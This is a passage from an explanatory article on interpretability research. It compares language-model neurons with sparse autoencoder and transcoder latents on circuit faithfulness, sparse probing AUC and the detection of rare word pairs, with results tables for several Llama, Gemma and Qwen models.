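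They calculated the derivative in two ways. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages it over several steps between the two activations. RelP calculates it once, in a simplified copy of the model that treats attention patterns, normalization and part of each neuron's gate as constants. RelP also halves the gradient through each gated neuron, because both of the neuron's factors depend on the input and its contribution would otherwise count twice.

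With integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. With RelP, neurons matched the latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and each is counted separately at every token position. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Arora and colleagues more cautiously describe neurons as competitive with SAEs.

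Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they wrongly treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Circuits built from these coordinates have to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from real neurons.

The comparison may have favored the SAEs because their circuits could include an error term, which neurons don't have. This term contains everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

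A small circuit shows that few units matter for one task. It isn't evidence of low firing density, which describes how often a unit fires over all text. The circuit Arora and colleagues found is small because few neurons affect the choice between "have" and "has". They applied no activation cut-off, so a neuron in the circuit may be nonzero on every token of ordinary text and only weakly active in the test sentence. Conversely, a latent that fires on one token in 5,000 may be necessary for the prediction every time it fires.

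Circuits may be sparse more because of the model than because of the choice of units. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model's computational graph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely next tokens. Many kinds of unit might therefore give small circuits on a task with only two possible answers.

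Neurons can match SAEs in these circuits but still have lower replacement scores than Gemma Scope transcoders because a replacement score measures everything that influences the prediction, while the agreement task measures only what distinguishes singular from plural.

A faithful circuit may still be hard to interpret. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions, leaving the other 234 unexplained. The 23 neurons formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's answer as expected. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

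Latent circuits have the same problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the SAE circuits that researchers interpreted in the study behind the agreement benchmark had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Recognising concepts with one unit

A layer may keep its effect on predictions without having a separate unit for each concept. Sparse probing, which Ye and colleagues also ran, uses a classifier to test for such units. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected the units whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained the classifier on those units' activations at the last token.

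Shabalin and Piotrowski ran these tasks on neurons and transcoder latents. With a single unit per task, neurons had a higher average AUC in all eight models:

| Model | Neurons | Transcoder latents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.856 | 0.845 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.022 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.802 | 0.045 |
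| Qwen 3 8B | 0.851 | 0.806 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.811 | 0.762 | 0.050 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.071 |

These neurons were probably dense, though it isn't clear whether they were thresholded. The main text describes them as top-k neurons, but the table's caption calls them dense, and the description of the method mentions splitting them by sign but not a cut-off.

The difference matters because weak activity helps on this test. Ye and colleagues found that keeping only ten neurons per token lowered probing accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06. That drop is larger than the neurons' lead in several of these models, although accuracy and AUC aren't on the same scale. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while the number of latents hardly mattered.

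AUC also gives a precise but incomplete detector little credit. If a unit is either on or off, and it fires on a share $h$ of the positive examples and a share $f$ of the negative ones, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

A latent that fires on two thirds of the positive examples and never on a negative one scores 0.83, about the latents' average on Gemma 3 4B. A dense neuron scores 0.85 if its activations on the two classes form overlapping bell curves with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. That neuron is constantly active on both classes, so its activations would not look like those of a detector for the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that a neuron may merely correlate with the property while its strongest activations represent something else.

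The results therefore show that single neurons carry at least as much information about these properties as single latents, but not that this holds for thresholded neurons or that the neurons represent the properties.

### Rare word pairs

Latents did better mostly on tasks that involved recognising particular word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "public health". The negative examples contain only one of the two words, so a unit that recognises only "social" or only "security" isn't enough. The test covers the first six layers of each model.

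Besides measuring the AUC, they checked whether the text that most strongly activates the chosen unit contains the pair. The AUC columns show the range over the six layers.

| Units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope latents | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
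| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka latents | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

Eight neurons together identify a pair almost as well as eight latents do, so the neurons contain the information. But it is spread over several neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else.

Matching the firing density wouldn't change this. A stricter cut-off for each neuron would remove its weakest activations first, so its top example would stay the same as long as the neuron still fired.

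The latents' main advantage is their number. In a sample of a billion tokens, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough negative examples. Giving each pair its own unit would use 57% of the 20,480 sign-split neurons in a Gemma 3 4B layer, but only 4% of the 262,000 latents. Because the layer also has much else to represent, its neurons have to represent more than one thing each.

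Sharing is worse for rare concepts. A pair that occurs 3,000 times in a billion tokens makes up 0.0003% of the text. If a unit fires on 0.02% of tokens, about the average for a latent, at most 1.5% of its firings can be on that pair. A unit devoted to the pair must fire far less often than average, and a wide dictionary has room for many such units.

Dictionary training also favours single latents for phrases like "social security", because only a few latents can be active on each token and a combination of several would use up more of them.

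But a wide, sparse dictionary doesn't necessarily learn word pairs. The Qwen latents in the table come from a Matryoshka transcoder, whose training requires smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. A plain top-k transcoder with the same number of latents and the same L0 had a similar AUC, but the top example contained the pair for only 2.6% of the 1,500 pairs, or about 39, compared with 9 for neurons and 326 for the Matryoshka version. Both dictionaries have a mean density of 0.012%, so width and rarity can't explain the difference. The training method must matter a great deal, and the 75.6% for Gemma Scope isn't typical of dictionaries.

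Neurons can also become more specific when a layer has more of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of each MLP layer into 128 small blocks and uses eight of them for each token. These blocks contain about 90,000 neurons per layer, and the model uses each block on an average of 6% of tokens. These neurons' top examples contained the pair in 20.1% of cases, nearly as often as the Matryoshka latents' did, though the models differ in many other ways.

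It is also uncertain whether the model processes these pairs as units. Word pairs are regular patterns in text, and Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs can find such patterns even in randomized models, which have learned nothing. Switching off a pair's latent and checking whether the model's predictions change mainly after that pair would be a more direct test than reading the latent's top example.
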